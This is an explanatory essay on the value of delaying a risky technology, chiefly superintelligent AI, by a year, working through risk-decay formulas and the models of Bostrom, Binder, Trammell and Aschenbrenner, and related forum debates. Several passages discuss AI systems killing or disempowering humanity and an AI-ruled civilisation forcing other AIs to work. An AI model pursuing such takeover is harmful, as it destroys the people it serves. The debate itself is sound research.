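# The value of delaying a risky technology by one year while safety research continues

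## What a one-year delay changes and how to count it

Some technologies carry a risk of irreversible harm, most of it when people first use them. If safety research can lower that risk beforehand, delaying first use gives researchers more time to do so, but it also postpones the technology's benefits and prolongs exposure to other dangers that the technology might remove. Philosophers and economists have studied this tradeoff mostly for advanced AI, but the reasoning applies equally to, for example, altering the atmosphere to cool the planet.

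If a technology would have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if launched today, and safety research removes 5 percent of the remaining risk each year, waiting a year lowers the risk at launch to 19 percent. This is an absolute reduction of one percentage point and a relative reduction of 5 percent, two figures that are easy to confuse. The 20 and 5 percent are round numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, not measurements.

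Treating the technology's arrival as a single launch is also a simplification. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) grants that AI far beyond human ability may instead arrive through a long series of advances and deployments. He models a single launch because this makes the trade-offs easier to see, and they should carry over to messier cases.

### The gain from one more year

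Bostrom's curve for the falling risk is about the simplest available. Write p0 for the risk of launching now and g for the annual decay rate, the fraction of the remaining risk that one more year of research removes. The risk of launching after t years is then

p(t) = p0 e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g).

r is the same decay rate in continuous time, so t can be a month as well as a year. For g = 0.05, r is about 0.0513. Since e^(−r) equals 1 − g, the risk after a whole number of years T is p0 (1 − g)^T. In the example, this is 20 percent multiplied by 0.95 once for each year of waiting.

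Moving the launch from year T to year T+1 lowers the risk by the difference between two neighbouring points on the curve:

p(T) − p(T+1) = p0 (1 − g)^T − p0 (1 − g)^(T+1) = p0 (1 − g)^T g.

In words, the gain is the risk still left in year T times the share of it that another year removes.

| Planned launch | Risk at launch | Gain from waiting one more year |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 20.0% | 1.00 point |
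| In 1 year | 19.0% | 0.95 point |
| In 5 years | 15.5% | 0.77 point |
| In 10 years | 12.0% | 0.60 point |
| In 20 years | 7.2% | 0.36 point |

The gains shrink each year because research removes the same share of a smaller remaining risk. Half of the original risk is gone after about thirteen and a half years, and the gains of all future years add up to the full 20 points. Real research may well move in bursts or stall, and the gain depends heavily on g, but the constant rate provides a baseline for measuring such departures.

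The formula also applies only if people can change the risk. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, defends this premise for AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the odds of disaster depend on how developers build and test their systems, and he rejects the comparison of AI development to a dice throw with fixed odds. If the odds were fixed, g would be zero, and so would the gain from every year in the table.

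### Comparing two histories

The one-year formula compares two complete scenarios. In the baseline, safety work continues as planned and the technology launches in year T. In the other, it launches a year later, after one more year of safety work. The value of the delay is the difference in value between the two scenarios.

Suppose a launch is planned for ten years from now and then delayed by one year. By year eleven, research will have brought the risk down from 20 percent to 11.4 percent, a fall of 8.6 percentage points. The delay accounts for only 0.6 of those points, because the other 8.0 come from ten years of work that the researchers would have done anyway.

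The gain shrinks further if the makers of the technology would have spent four extra months on tests anyway. A rule that imposes a one-year wait then adds only eight months, and for a launch due today the gain drops from 1 point to about 0.66. The gain disappears if researchers can do nothing useful until a late prototype exists and the delay holds up the prototype too. The same amount of useful research then happens before launch with or without the delay, so the launch is just as dangerous. A delay may also change things other than research, such as who launches first, and a complete comparison would include them.

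### Hazards, states and steps

Comparing a lower risk at launch with the dangers of waiting requires a common measure. The usual choice is the hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that something happens now, given that it has not happened yet. For example, Bostrom puts the hazard of death for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries at 0.05 to 0.08 percent a year. This hazard rises steeply later in life. The essay *Survivorship curves and existential risk* describes human mortality as a constant hazard plus one that grows exponentially with age.

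The cumulative hazard, H, is the sum of the hazard over a period. The probability that the event happens during that period is 1 − e^(−H). *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses this form for the survival of civilisation. Greenberg (2018), who warns against ignoring small risks that people take repeatedly, reports that 8 in 100 users of a copper coil have an unwanted pregnancy within ten years. If the hazard is constant, H over the decade is 0.083, or about 0.8 percent a year. The probability is close to H when H is small, but falls further below it as H grows. A hazard of 2.5 percent a year for forty years gives H = 1, but the probability of death in that time is 63 percent rather than 100 percent, because the hazard applies only to people who are still alive.

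A state risk accumulates with the time spent in a situation. A step risk comes from moving into a new situation, and its size does not generally depend on how long the move takes. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, an entry on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, traces this distinction to Bostrom's earlier book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom's recent paper illustrates both with a patient who has severe heart disease. The untreated disease is a state risk because each day without an operation adds a small chance of a fatal heart attack. The operation is a step risk with a high chance of death, and waiting does not change that chance unless the surgeon improves in the meantime.

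In the running example, the launch corresponds to the operation, and the background risk, meaning the risk of death or catastrophe from other causes while waiting to launch, corresponds to the disease. Both add to the cumulative hazard. A launch with a 20 percent risk adds 0.223 at once, and one with a 19 percent risk adds 0.211, so the year of research removes 0.012. If a successful launch would end the background risk, waiting improves the overall odds of survival as long as the background hazard for the year is below 0.012, or roughly 1.2 percent.

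If the danger comes from a level of technology the world has already reached, a one-year delay means another year of exposure to that danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner object, in the later version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), that much of the literature treats technological stagnation as perfectly safe, which it cannot be once any risky technology exists.

### Postponing a catastrophe and preventing one

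Suppose the extra year of research achieves nothing. The risk at launch is still 20 percent, and the delay has only postponed it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the general point with a future that holds a series of risky experiments, each with its own odds of disaster. Running the experiments sooner or later does not change the probability of catastrophe. It falls only if people skip some of the experiments or make them safer.

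Delaying a catastrophe has some value even if it still happens, because people live through the extra time. The forum post *How would you estimate the value of delaying AGI by 1 day* estimates that value in dollars. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.) With a 10 percent chance of extinction and a world population rounded up to ten billion, one day of delay yields a billion expected days of life. The post values each day of life at about 50 cents, based on what the charity evaluator GiveWell expects to pay to save a life, so a day of delay is worth about half a billion dollars. The estimate omits as negligible the losses from waiting in the 90 percent of cases where all goes well, but Bostrom considers those losses decisive. The post also acknowledges that anyone concerned mainly with future generations should care only whether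 the delay makes extinction less likely.

In the running example, postponing a 20 percent risk of death by a year is worth 0.2 years, or about ten weeks, to a person with forty years of ordinary life ahead. Lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth a further 1 percent of the remaining thirty-nine years, or about twenty weeks. Both figures assume for now that the technology would neither lengthen nor improve that life. The two effects are therefore of the same order of magnitude for one person. If the lives of later generations also count, the value of lowering the risk grows with the length of the future, while the value of postponing it stays at 0.2 years for each person now alive.

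### The account

Three main terms make up the value of the year:

value of the delay = (risk removed × what is at stake) − (background risk × what is at stake) − (benefits that arrive late).

Delaying a launch due today by one year reduces the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. The stakes are everything that a catastrophe would destroy and a successful launch would preserve or add. The background term covers only the dangers that the technology would have removed, since the rest are the same with or without the delay, and it applies only in the 81 percent of cases in which the later launch would have gone well. Delay also postpones the benefits in the 80 percent of cases in which an immediate launch would have succeeded, so the world gets an ordinary year instead of a better one. The extra year of life from postponing a catastrophe counts as a small credit, equal to 0.2 of an ordinary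 year for everyone alive.

Each loss should be counted only once. If a patient dies during the year of a disease that the technology would have cured, an analyst can count the death either as a death from background risk or as a benefit that came too late. Counting it as both would make waiting look worse than it is.

The risk at launch, the decay rate, the background hazard and the number of cures a launch would bring are matters of fact, even if they are poorly known. How much to count the lives of people not yet born, and whether to count a year of life for less because it lies far in the future, are questions of value that more evidence about the technology would not settle.

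Some terms that look like plain measurements depend on values, and the background risk is the clearest example. For someone who counts only the end of humanity, it is the yearly risk of extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, cited by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, estimate that natural causes contribute less than one in 870,000 a year. Human-made dangers such as nuclear war add to this, but they would have to be about ten thousand times as large as the natural risk to reach the threshold of 1.2 percent. Someone who counts each living person's death will start from Bostrom's figure of 2.5 percent a year, about twice the threshold. That figure corresponds to an average of forty remaining years of life, and in his model a successful launch would remove almost all of this risk. The same delay therefore improves the odds if one counts only extinction and worsens them if one counts individual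 deaths, even when both sides agree on the facts.

The value of a one-year delay depends on whose lives and which benefits are counted. On the impersonal view, people who may live later count too, so survival outweighs any lost year and even a slight cut in the risk can justify a long wait, as Bostrom argued in 2003. On the person-affecting view, which he adopts in the recent paper, only people who exist now count, and many of them will die during the wait. Economists such as Charles Jones weigh the danger against the growth the technology would bring, and find that the result depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

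The remaining view holds that a year during rapid AI progress could remove much of the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up, and in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he hopes that "even an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also wants a slowdown, but in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years. The technology with the 20 percent risk will be the test case for all four views, with 5 percent as the starting value of g.

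## The view that survival outweighs any lost year

On the impersonal view, the loss from human extinction includes everyone who would have lived later, and they could vastly outnumber the people alive today. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom worked out what this implies for delay.

Bostrom concludes that utilitarians, who judge actions by the total wellbeing they produce, should make technological development as safe as possible rather than as fast as possible. He accepts that delay causes an extremely large loss. With very advanced technology, the reachable part of the universe could support an enormous number of people living happy lives, and those lives go unlived for every year that the technology is missing. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a realistic delay of years or decades would lose only a tiny fraction of the future, whereas extinction would lose all of it.

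### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom's argument is about existential risk, the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. He estimates that lowering this risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

To see where the figure comes from, suppose that civilisation will last N years if it survives, that each of those years is equally good, and that a later start does not move the end date. A delay of D years then leaves N − D good years. If s is the chance of survival without the delay, a delay that adds one percentage point breaks even when

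(s + 0.01)(N − D) = sN, so D/N = 0.01/(s + 0.01).

When s is close to 1, the break-even delay is about 1 percent of the future. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, and galaxies last longer than a billion years. In the running example, s is 0.80, so the break-even delay is one part in 81, or about twelve million years of a billion-year future. A one-year delay would break even if it lowered the risk by as little as one part in a billion.

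This only works if the future is that long. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts we have good grounds to expect it. According to an EA Forum *Summary* of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, a future of astronomical value requires a "time of perils", a short period of high risk followed by a risk below 1 percent per century. Thorstad examines three arguments for such a drop and finds none of them convincing. One is that humanity's power has grown faster than its wisdom, and that the risk will become extremely low once wisdom catches up. Bostrom, Toby Ord and Carl Sagan have all suggested this, but Thorstad thinks nobody has stated it precisely, and he finds both of the precise versions he considers unconvincing. Another is that existential risk follows a Kuznets curve, rising at first and then falling as societies develop.

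The figure of ten million years is far too high unless risk falls a lot. If the danger from all sources stays at 1 percent per century, humanity can expect to last about ten thousand years, and reducing risk by one percentage point is worth roughly a hundred years of delay. At 20 percent per century, it can expect to last about 450 years, and the same reduction is worth four or five years of delay. So if Thorstad is right, a percentage point is worth far less than ten million years, but a one-year delay that reduces risk by a full point is still worthwhile.

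Discounting has a similar effect. Bostrom's utilitarian gives a happy year the same weight whenever it occurs. Someone who counts each year for 1 percent less than the year before, perhaps because the distant future is so hard to predict, values even an endless future at only about a hundred present years. A one-year delay then loses about 1 percent of the total. In the running example, waiting a year raises the value only from 0.80 to about 0.802 (0.81 × 0.99). The claim that survival outweighs any lost year therefore holds only if the future is long and the discount rate is close to zero.

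### When to stop waiting

Bostrom's figure also leaves out the risk that humanity goes extinct from other causes during the delay. If that risk is 0.1 percent a year, humanity has only an even chance of lasting another 700 years, and it would almost certainly not survive a ten-million-year delay to benefit from the safer technology.

In 2021, Damon Binder published a simple model that takes this into account. His example is a superintelligent AI system, but he notes that the same question arises for geoengineering and for biological research that could permanently reduce the risk of pandemics. In the model, humanity faces a background extinction rate h and can launch the technology at any time. The launch either succeeds, and humanity achieves its full potential, or fails, and humanity goes extinct. The only goal is to make success as likely as possible, so a year's delay does no harm in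 itself, but humanity could go extinct during it.

The chance of surviving until year t is e^(−ht), and the chance that a launch in that year goes well is 1 − p(t). The overall chance of success is therefore

W(t) = e^(−ht) (1 − p(t)).

To find the best date, take the derivative:

W′(t) = e^(−ht) [−p′(t) − h(1 − p(t))].

The first term in the brackets is the rate at which research lowers the risk, and the second is the rate at which background danger reduces the chance of success. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the first is larger. Since 1 − p(t) never exceeds 1, the first is always larger when the risk at launch falls by more than h a year. In the running example, the risk initially falls by about one percentage point a year, ten times a background risk of 0.1 percent.

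When research removes a constant share of the remaining risk, −p′(t) equals r p(t). The best moment to launch is when the two terms are equal:

r p = h(1 − p), or p/(1 − p) = h/r.

Solving for p gives a launch threshold of h/(h + r). The threshold does not depend on the technology's initial risk. A higher initial risk only increases the time it takes to reach the threshold.

If h is 0.1 percent and g is 5 percent, r is 0.0513 and the threshold is 1.9 percent. Research takes about 46 years to lower the risk from 20 percent to that threshold. Over that time, humanity faces a 4.5 percent risk of extinction from other causes, but the overall chance of success rises from 80 to almost 94 percent. The first year of waiting contributes 0.81 × e^(−0.001) − 0.80, or about 0.92 percentage points. This is the one point of risk that research removes, minus 0.08 points for the risk of extinction from other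 causes during that year.

The background risk is poorly known, and the answer changes a great deal if it is ten times smaller or larger:

| Background extinction risk | Net gain from the first year | Risk at which to launch | Length of the wait | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% a year | 0.99 points | 0.19% | 90 years | 98.9% |
| 0.1% a year | 0.92 points | 1.9% | 46 years | 93.7% |
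| 1% a year | 0.19 points | 16.3% | 4 years | 80.4% |

Above about 1.3 percent a year, launching at once is the best choice in the model. This threshold is slightly higher than the 1.2 percent threshold for waiting a full year, because research removes the most risk at the start of the year, so waiting a few months can be worthwhile even when waiting a full year is not.

When the background risk is small, each further tenfold reduction in it adds about 45 years to the wait. If natural causes were the only background danger, at one in 870,000 a year, the wait would be about 177 years. It would also require research to keep removing 5 percent of the risk each year throughout, which nobody can promise. The exact date matters much less than the decision to wait at all. With a background risk of 0.1 percent, launching after 30 years instead of 46 gives a 92.9 percent chance of success, less than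 one percentage point below the maximum.

Binder also derives a limit on the wait that does not depend on the speed of research. An immediate launch in the running example has an 80 percent chance of success. If humanity's chance of surviving the wait is below 80 percent, waiting must be worse, even if research makes the technology perfectly safe. With a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, the chance of surviving falls below 80 percent after 223 years. A similar limit exists for any technology, however dangerous, as long as the background risk never falls below some fixed level above zero, because humanity would eventually die of something else while waiting.

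The rule for the best launch date depends on the shape of the risk curve. If the risk fell by one percentage point every year, in a straight line as Stephen McAleese assumes, it would be best to wait the twenty years until it reached zero. If research stalled for a decade before a breakthrough, another year of waiting would have negative value during the stall, and a rule based only on the current year would lead to a launch before the breakthrough. Binder warns that in such a case waiting can lower the odds for a while but still improve them in the end.

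His model also shows why individual governments may want to launch sooner than humanity should. With his illustrative values, a 10 percent annual decay rate and a background risk of 0.1 percent, humanity should launch when the risk of doing so has fallen to about 1 percent. But a government that fears nuclear war cares about its own destruction, which is far more likely than human extinction. If it puts that danger at 1 percent a year, it will accept a launch risk of about 9 percent.

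Binder worries that publishing a new safety technique could therefore backfire. If the technique lowers the risk from 15 to 5 percent, this government will launch immediately, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait. The technique still helps if the government would otherwise have launched later at 9 percent, but it does harm if someone would otherwise have restrained the government until the technology was much safer.

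### If AI replaced humanity

Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development, disputes the assumption made so far that a failed launch would mean the loss of the entire future. An asteroid that destroyed all complex life would also prevent any later civilisation, but an AI system that killed or disempowered humanity might go on to build a civilisation of its own, with a great many minds whose lives could go well or badly. Utilitarianism gives no special weight to any species, so on Barnett's account a utilitarian has to count those minds too.

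He concludes that the usual case for delaying AI depends on a preference for the survival of the human species, not on utilitarianism. In his view, being replaced by AI would resemble the ordinary replacement of one generation by the next. Everyone alive would die, which he considers terrible, but someone else would carry on. In the comments on Katja Grace's essay *Winning the power to lose* (2025), he adds that people who might be born centuries from now are only potential people, whose moral status is less clear than that of existing people. Setting the distant future aside, he decides the matter by the interests of people now alive, which he thinks favour speed.

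Barnett allows that a utilitarian might support a delay, for example on evidence that AI systems will lack consciousness, cause immense suffering, or care less than humans do about the wellbeing of others. He objects that advocates of delay rarely make these arguments. Many even hold theories of consciousness on which advanced AI would probably be conscious.

Some readers objected that Barnett had reversed the burden of proof. They said he was making a strong claim, that an AI civilisation would be about as valuable as a human one, without offering evidence for it. He replied that the uncertainty is symmetric, since the AI civilisation could also be much better than ours. His critics disagree. They argue that each human generation shares most of its values with the next through common genes and culture, and they see no comparable reason for AI systems to share them. Barnett responds that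 future AI systems will not have random goals, because people will train them on human data.

In the discussion of Grace's essay, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, asks how an AI civilisation would score by Barnett's standard, which defines value by whether beings get what they want. He thinks the value of possible futures could differ by many orders of magnitude. The ruling AI might create vast numbers of other AI systems and force them to work against their preferences. If most AI systems wanted to make as many copies of themselves as possible, most would lack the resources and remain unsatisfied. Or simple machines might do nearly all the work, leaving very few minds with any preferences. A universe under AI control could therefore have some value but far less than was possible.

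Other critics accept part of Barnett's charge. They say they value the continuation of human civilisation for its own sake and see nothing wrong with that. Their position is coherent, but it means the case for delay no longer follows from utilitarianism alone.

If a future under AI control has a fraction v of the value of a human future, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth only 1 − v percent of the human future's value. With v at 0.9, the break-even delay falls from about ten million years to about one million, so Bostrom's comparison still strongly favors reducing the risk. Lost years alone would outweigh the reduction in risk only if the two futures were almost exactly equal in expected value or the AI future were better.

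Background risk makes Barnett's objection much stronger. A pandemic that wipes out humanity leaves no AI civilisation behind, whereas a failed AI launch might. In Binder's formula, this means replacing p with p(1 − v). With v at 0.5 and a background risk of 0.1 percent, the best wait drops from 46 years to 32. With v at 0.9, it drops to less than one year. Someone who thinks a successor civilisation would be nearly as good as ours therefore has a reason to launch early.

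None of this applies to a technology such as geoengineering, because if it went wrong and killed everyone, nothing would be left to take humanity's place.

### How much risk people would accept to save a year

Several people discussing Grace's essay say by how many percentage points a one-year delay of AI would have to reduce existential risk to be worthwhile. These figures reflect how much the writer values a year, or thinks others value it, and are not estimates of how much risk a year of research would remove.

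Greenblatt would delay for a year to reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Part of that threshold reflects background danger rather than his values, since he puts the chance of an outside shock, such as a war or a pandemic that leaves AI in worse hands, at around 1 percent a year. If deaths during the wait were the only downside, he would delay for as little as 0.002 points. About 0.7 percent of the population dies each year, so he weights humanity's survival several hundred times as heavily as he would if he simply counted present deaths.

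Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought 0.1 points far overstated the risk society would accept. He would be extremely surprised if any government knowingly took a 0.1 percent risk of extinction to get advanced AI a year earlier, and suggested 0.01 instead. When Greenblatt explained that his figure included outside shocks, Habryka agreed that it made sense on that basis.

Logan Riggs based the figure of 1 point on the fact that about 1 percent of the world's population dies each year. He counted only people already alive. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, pointed out that the result depends on this choice, and Riggs agreed that counting future people would drastically lower it.

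Barnett also thinks common sense supports a figure closer to 1 point than to 0.1. His evidence is that societies spend heavily on health care and very little on preventing extinction, that governments run up debt, and that birth rates are falling. Greenblatt doubts that this behaviour supports a figure as high as 1 point. He notes that people also spend little on defeating ageing, and he thinks they care more about whether their children will live full lives than about whether the old will live longer. He takes the death rate of Americans in their thirties, about 0.25 percent a year, halves it to reflect concern for children, and again arrives at roughly 0.1 points, although he says he has little sympathy for deriving values from behaviour in this way.

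Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much the research reduces the risk. In the running example, the first year of delay lowers the risk by one full point. That is ten times the reduction Greenblatt requires overall to accept a year's delay, and exactly the reduction Riggs requires. If the required reduction stays fixed while each year's gain shrinks, further waiting stops being worthwhile after about 45 years for a requirement of 0.1 points, 90 years for 0.01 and 121 years for 0.002. For a requirement of 1 point, waiting beyond the first year is never worthwhile.

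Two people may therefore agree or disagree about a delay whether or not they require the same reduction in extinction risk to justify it. Barnett, for example, puts the chance that AI directly causes human extinction within thirty years at about 4 percent, and he doubts that a one-year pause would reduce it meaningfully. If he is right about the pause, it would not be justified even for someone who requires a reduction of only 0.1 percentage points, let alone 1.

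A commenter on *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger*, an essay by Nate Soares (2025), objects on other grounds to accepting a 1 percent risk of extinction for each year of faster progress. The commenter argues that anyone who did so consistently would more likely than not cause extinction within a century. The arithmetic is right, since a 1 percent risk taken every year for a hundred years gives a 63 percent chance of extinction. But the argument assumes a new risk every year, as might happen with a series of increasingly powerful systems. If there is only one launch, people take its risk once, however much risk they would accept to gain a year.

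In a reply to this comment, one writer doubts that the choice between the two rates matters much for policy at present. He expects safety work to remove so much risk that waiting about ten years to build AI far beyond human ability would probably make sense even at 1 point a year. He puts the chance that the world does anything close to this at around 7 percent.

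## The view that a year of waiting costs the lives of people now alive

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. These deaths hardly affect the best launch date on the impersonal view, because the people who might live later are far more numerous, but they are the main harm of waiting on the person-affecting view, provided that the technology could have prevented them.

Bostrom argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could prevent nearly all of these deaths. He therefore rejects the common comparison of AI development to Russian roulette. People can stay safe by refusing to play Russian roulette, but those who refuse superintelligence will still die, most of them within a few decades. He prefers the comparison to a heart patient, for whom refusing the operation is also dangerous. He does not claim that the person-affecting view is correct, only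 that its implications are worth working out.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom's simplest calculation uses two life expectancies. He assumes that the average person would live 40 more years without superintelligence, since people worldwide live to about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. After a successful launch, he assumes that medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. People would then live roughly 1,400 more years on average (1/0.0007) and die almost only of accidents and other external causes.

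If an immediate launch kills everyone with probability x, it gives people more expected life than never launching as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97 percent.

This high limit depends on how much life a success adds. If people could expect 60 more years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if those years were twice as good as life today. The comparison also leaves out the option of launching later. A patient might accept an operation with a 90 percent death rate if the only alternative were no operation, but still prefer to wait a year if surgeons were about to halve that rate.

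### The best date to launch

To find the best launch date, Bostrom assumes a constant yearly hazard of death, m0 before the launch and m1 after a successful one. The average remaining life is therefore 1/m0 = 40 years before and 1/m1 = 1,400 years after. The risk that the launch fails falls with the waiting time t as p0 e^(−rt), and a failed launch kills everyone.

The expected life of someone alive today has two parts. The first is the time before the launch. The chance of still being alive after s years is e^(−m0 s), and summing this from now until the launch at time t gives (1 − e^(−m0 t))/m0. The second part is the 1/m1 years after the launch, which the person gets only by surviving until then, with probability e^(−m0 t), and only if the launch succeeds, with probability 1 − p0 e^(−rt). Together,

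E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0 t))/m0 + e^(−m0 t) (1 − p0 e^(−rt))/m1.

The derivative shows whether a little more waiting adds to this total:

E′(t) = e^(−m0 t) [1 − m0/m1 + p0 (m0 + r) e^(−rt)/m1].

At the best date the bracket is zero. Multiplying it by m1 and rearranging gives

p0 e^(−rt) = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r).

The left side is the risk at launch, so the right side is the level of risk at which people should stop waiting. Solving for t gives the length of the wait:

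t* = (1/r) ln[p0 (m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)].

If the expression inside the logarithm is 1 or less, the risk is already below the threshold and the best choice is to launch at once.

Binder's threshold for humanity as a whole was h/(h + r), where h is humanity's annual hazard of extinction and r is the rate at which research reduces the technology's risk. Bostrom's threshold uses nearly the same formula, but with each person's annual hazard of death as h. It is slightly lower than the formula gives because people still die occasionally after a successful launch. The different choice of hazard accounts for most of the disagreement between the two views. If research removes 5 percent of the risk a year, a background extinction risk of 0.1 percent gives a threshold of 1.9 percent, while Bostrom's 2.5 percent hazard of death gives about 32 percent.

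For a technology with an initial risk of 50 percent and an annual decay rate of 5 percent, r is 0.0513 and the threshold is 0.0243/0.0763, or 32 percent. Research takes ln(0.50/0.318)/0.0513, or about 8.8 years, to lower the risk to that level. By Bostrom's formula, launching then gives each person 774 expected years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch. Waiting 40 years would lower the risk to 6 percent, but 63 percent of the people alive today would have died by then, and the expected total would be 507 years.

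Faster research does not always mean a longer wait. With the same initial risk of 50 percent, Bostrom finds that it is best to launch immediately if research removes 1 percent of the risk a year, after 9.4 years if it removes 10 percent, and after 1.7 years if it removes 90 percent. Very slow research is not worth waiting for, and very fast research soon finishes most of the job. (His table contains at least one misprint. A reader who recoded the model found that for an initial risk of 95 percent and a decay rate of 1 percent the wait should be 31.4 years, not 14.3.)

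The recommended wait gets shorter as research lowers the risk. The same reader worried that people who repeated the calculation every year would always get the same advice and never launch, because the average person would always have 40 years left. In the 50 percent example, however, one year of research lowers the risk to 47.5 percent, and the formula then gives a remaining wait of 7.8 years. The launch date moves later only if research falls behind schedule.

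### One year in the running example

In the running example, the risk of 20 percent is already below the 32 percent threshold, so under Bostrom's formula it is better to launch immediately. Launching immediately gives each person 0.80 × 1,400 = 1,120 expected years. Launching a year later gives 1,107, a loss of about 13 years per person. The table breaks down this loss and repeats the calculation for a success that brings a life expectancy of only 60 years. All the figures are calculated from Bostrom's formula and are not results he reports.

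| Effect of a one-year delay, in expected years per person | Success brings 1,400 years | Success brings 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk at launch | +14.0 | +0.6 |
| Deaths during the year that a successful launch would have prevented | −27.2 | −0.4 |
| A year lived before a possible catastrophe | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Total | −13.0 | +0.4 |

With a life expectancy of 1,400 years after a successful launch, the delay would break even if research removed 9.8 percent of the risk in that year instead of 5 percent. At 5 percent, it would break even with a life expectancy of about 99 years. The case for an immediate launch therefore depends on the technology doing far more than curing some major diseases. If a technology does not extend life at all, as with geoengineering, launching it a year sooner would prevent far fewer deaths, and the delay is worthwhile.

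The third row is the value of postponing a catastrophe that may happen anyway. The forum estimate for a one-day delay of AGI consists entirely of this term. It leaves out the loss in the 90 percent of cases without a catastrophe, on the grounds that AI would have to be extremely powerful and well aligned to make the average life even twice as good. This accounts for the quality of life but not its length. On Bostrom's assumptions, each of the 170,000 people who die during the day would have had a 90 percent chance of another 1,400 years. That is an expected loss of about 78 billion days of life, compared with the one billion days that the delay adds. In the table, the extra year matters little when success brings 1,400 years of life, but it makes up half of the small gain when success brings 60.

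The loss of 13 years also depends on Bostrom's assumption of a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year. At that rate, about 205 million of the 8.2 billion people now alive would die in the coming year. The actual number is about 62 million, or 0.76 percent. The constant rate gives the right average lifespan, but it spreads deaths evenly over time, while most people die in old age. If 0.76 percent of people die during the year of waiting, the second row shrinks from 27.2 years to 7.8, and the delay gains about 6 years per person instead of losing 13. The delay then breaks even at a decay rate of only 2.7 percent.

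A rough count of lives gives the same result. One percentage point of risk corresponds to 82 million expected deaths, more than the 62 million people who die in a year. The death rate of today's population will climb as it ages, so this correction matters most for short delays. Finding the best launch date would require a model with realistic ages, but for a single year starting now, assuming a constant hazard overstates the harm of waiting.

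### Discounting, better lives and very long lives

Bostrom then adds three complications one at a time, keeping the earlier ones. The table shows the best length of wait in each version if research removes 10 percent of the risk each year.

| What the calculation includes | Initial risk of 20% | Initial risk of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Also a discount rate of 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
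| Also a life twice as good after launch | No wait | 6.7 years |
| Also a diminishing value of extra years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

With discounting at 3 percent a year, 1,400 years of expected life are worth about 33 present years and 40 years are worth about 18. The successful outcome is then less than twice as good as ordinary life, where before it was 35 times as good. People have less reason to hurry and more to lose. The highest acceptable risk for launching now rather than never drops from 97 to 44 percent, and the threshold for launching at once becomes

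(m0 − m1)/(m0 + ρ + r),

where ρ is the discount rate. With a decay rate of 5 percent, it falls from 32 to 23 percent. The running example's 20 percent is still below that, but not by much.

A better life after the launch has the opposite effect. If life becomes twice as good, the threshold rises from 23 percent to 37 percent, and if it becomes ten times as good, to 49 percent. Even an infinitely good life would raise it only to 52 percent. The effect levels off because waiting changes the probability of reaching the better life, not how good it is. Once that life is worth far more than the present one, the case for waiting a little longer depends on whether research raises the chance of a successful launch by enough to outweigh the risk of dying before it and the discounting of a later benefit.

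A large improvement in the quality of life can also reverse the effect of discounting. With an initial risk of 50 percent and a decay rate of 10 percent, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent lengthens the best wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years if the quality of life stays the same. If life becomes twice as good, the same increase shortens the best wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

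So far, the calculation treats a life of 1,400 years as worth exactly 35 lives of 40 years. But few people would toss a coin for double their remaining lifespan if tails meant immediate death, which suggests that each extra year is worth less than the one before. Bostrom models this by making the value of x discounted, quality-adjusted years proportional to x^0.74, an exponent in line with estimates from health economics. Doubling a life then makes it only 1.67 times as valuable, which is too little to justify the coin toss. People should also wait longer before a launch, though not as long as with discounting alone.

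One reader called the 1,400-year figure arbitrary and suggested that a million or a billion years would have favored immediate launch in all but extreme cases. Bostrom agreed that the choice was somewhat arbitrary, saying he made it to show that life expectancy can rise even at high risks, but replied that his fuller models would not give that result even with a billion-year lifespan. His simplest timing model does not give it either. With an initial risk of 50 percent and a decay rate of 5 percent, an unlimited lifespan shortens the best wait only from 8.8 to 8.2 years, for the same reason that quality gains level off.

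### Old and young, rich and poor

A year's delay affects people very differently, which an average doesn't show. In the running example, waiting benefits anyone whose chance of dying that year is below about 1.3 percent. In rich countries, most people pass that level of risk in their sixties. Younger people gain because the risk at launch is lower, but older and seriously ill people may die before the launch.

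Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off would favour an earlier launch. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a catastrophe and more to gain from a success, and many of them could die before a later launch. He notes that people in poor countries have a lower average remaining life expectancy than people in rich countries, even though they are younger on average, so their youth does not imply that they would prefer a later launch.

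It is less obvious how a person's age should affect their priority. If people with few years left count as worse off, the old get more weight and the best launch date is earlier. If people who have already lived many years count as better off, the young get more weight and the best date is later. Bostrom rejects this second standard. He imagines two patients, aged 10 and 20, who will both die at 30 unless they receive a therapy that would let them live to 50. There is only one dose, and he sees no reason to favour the 10-year-old merely for having lived less so far.

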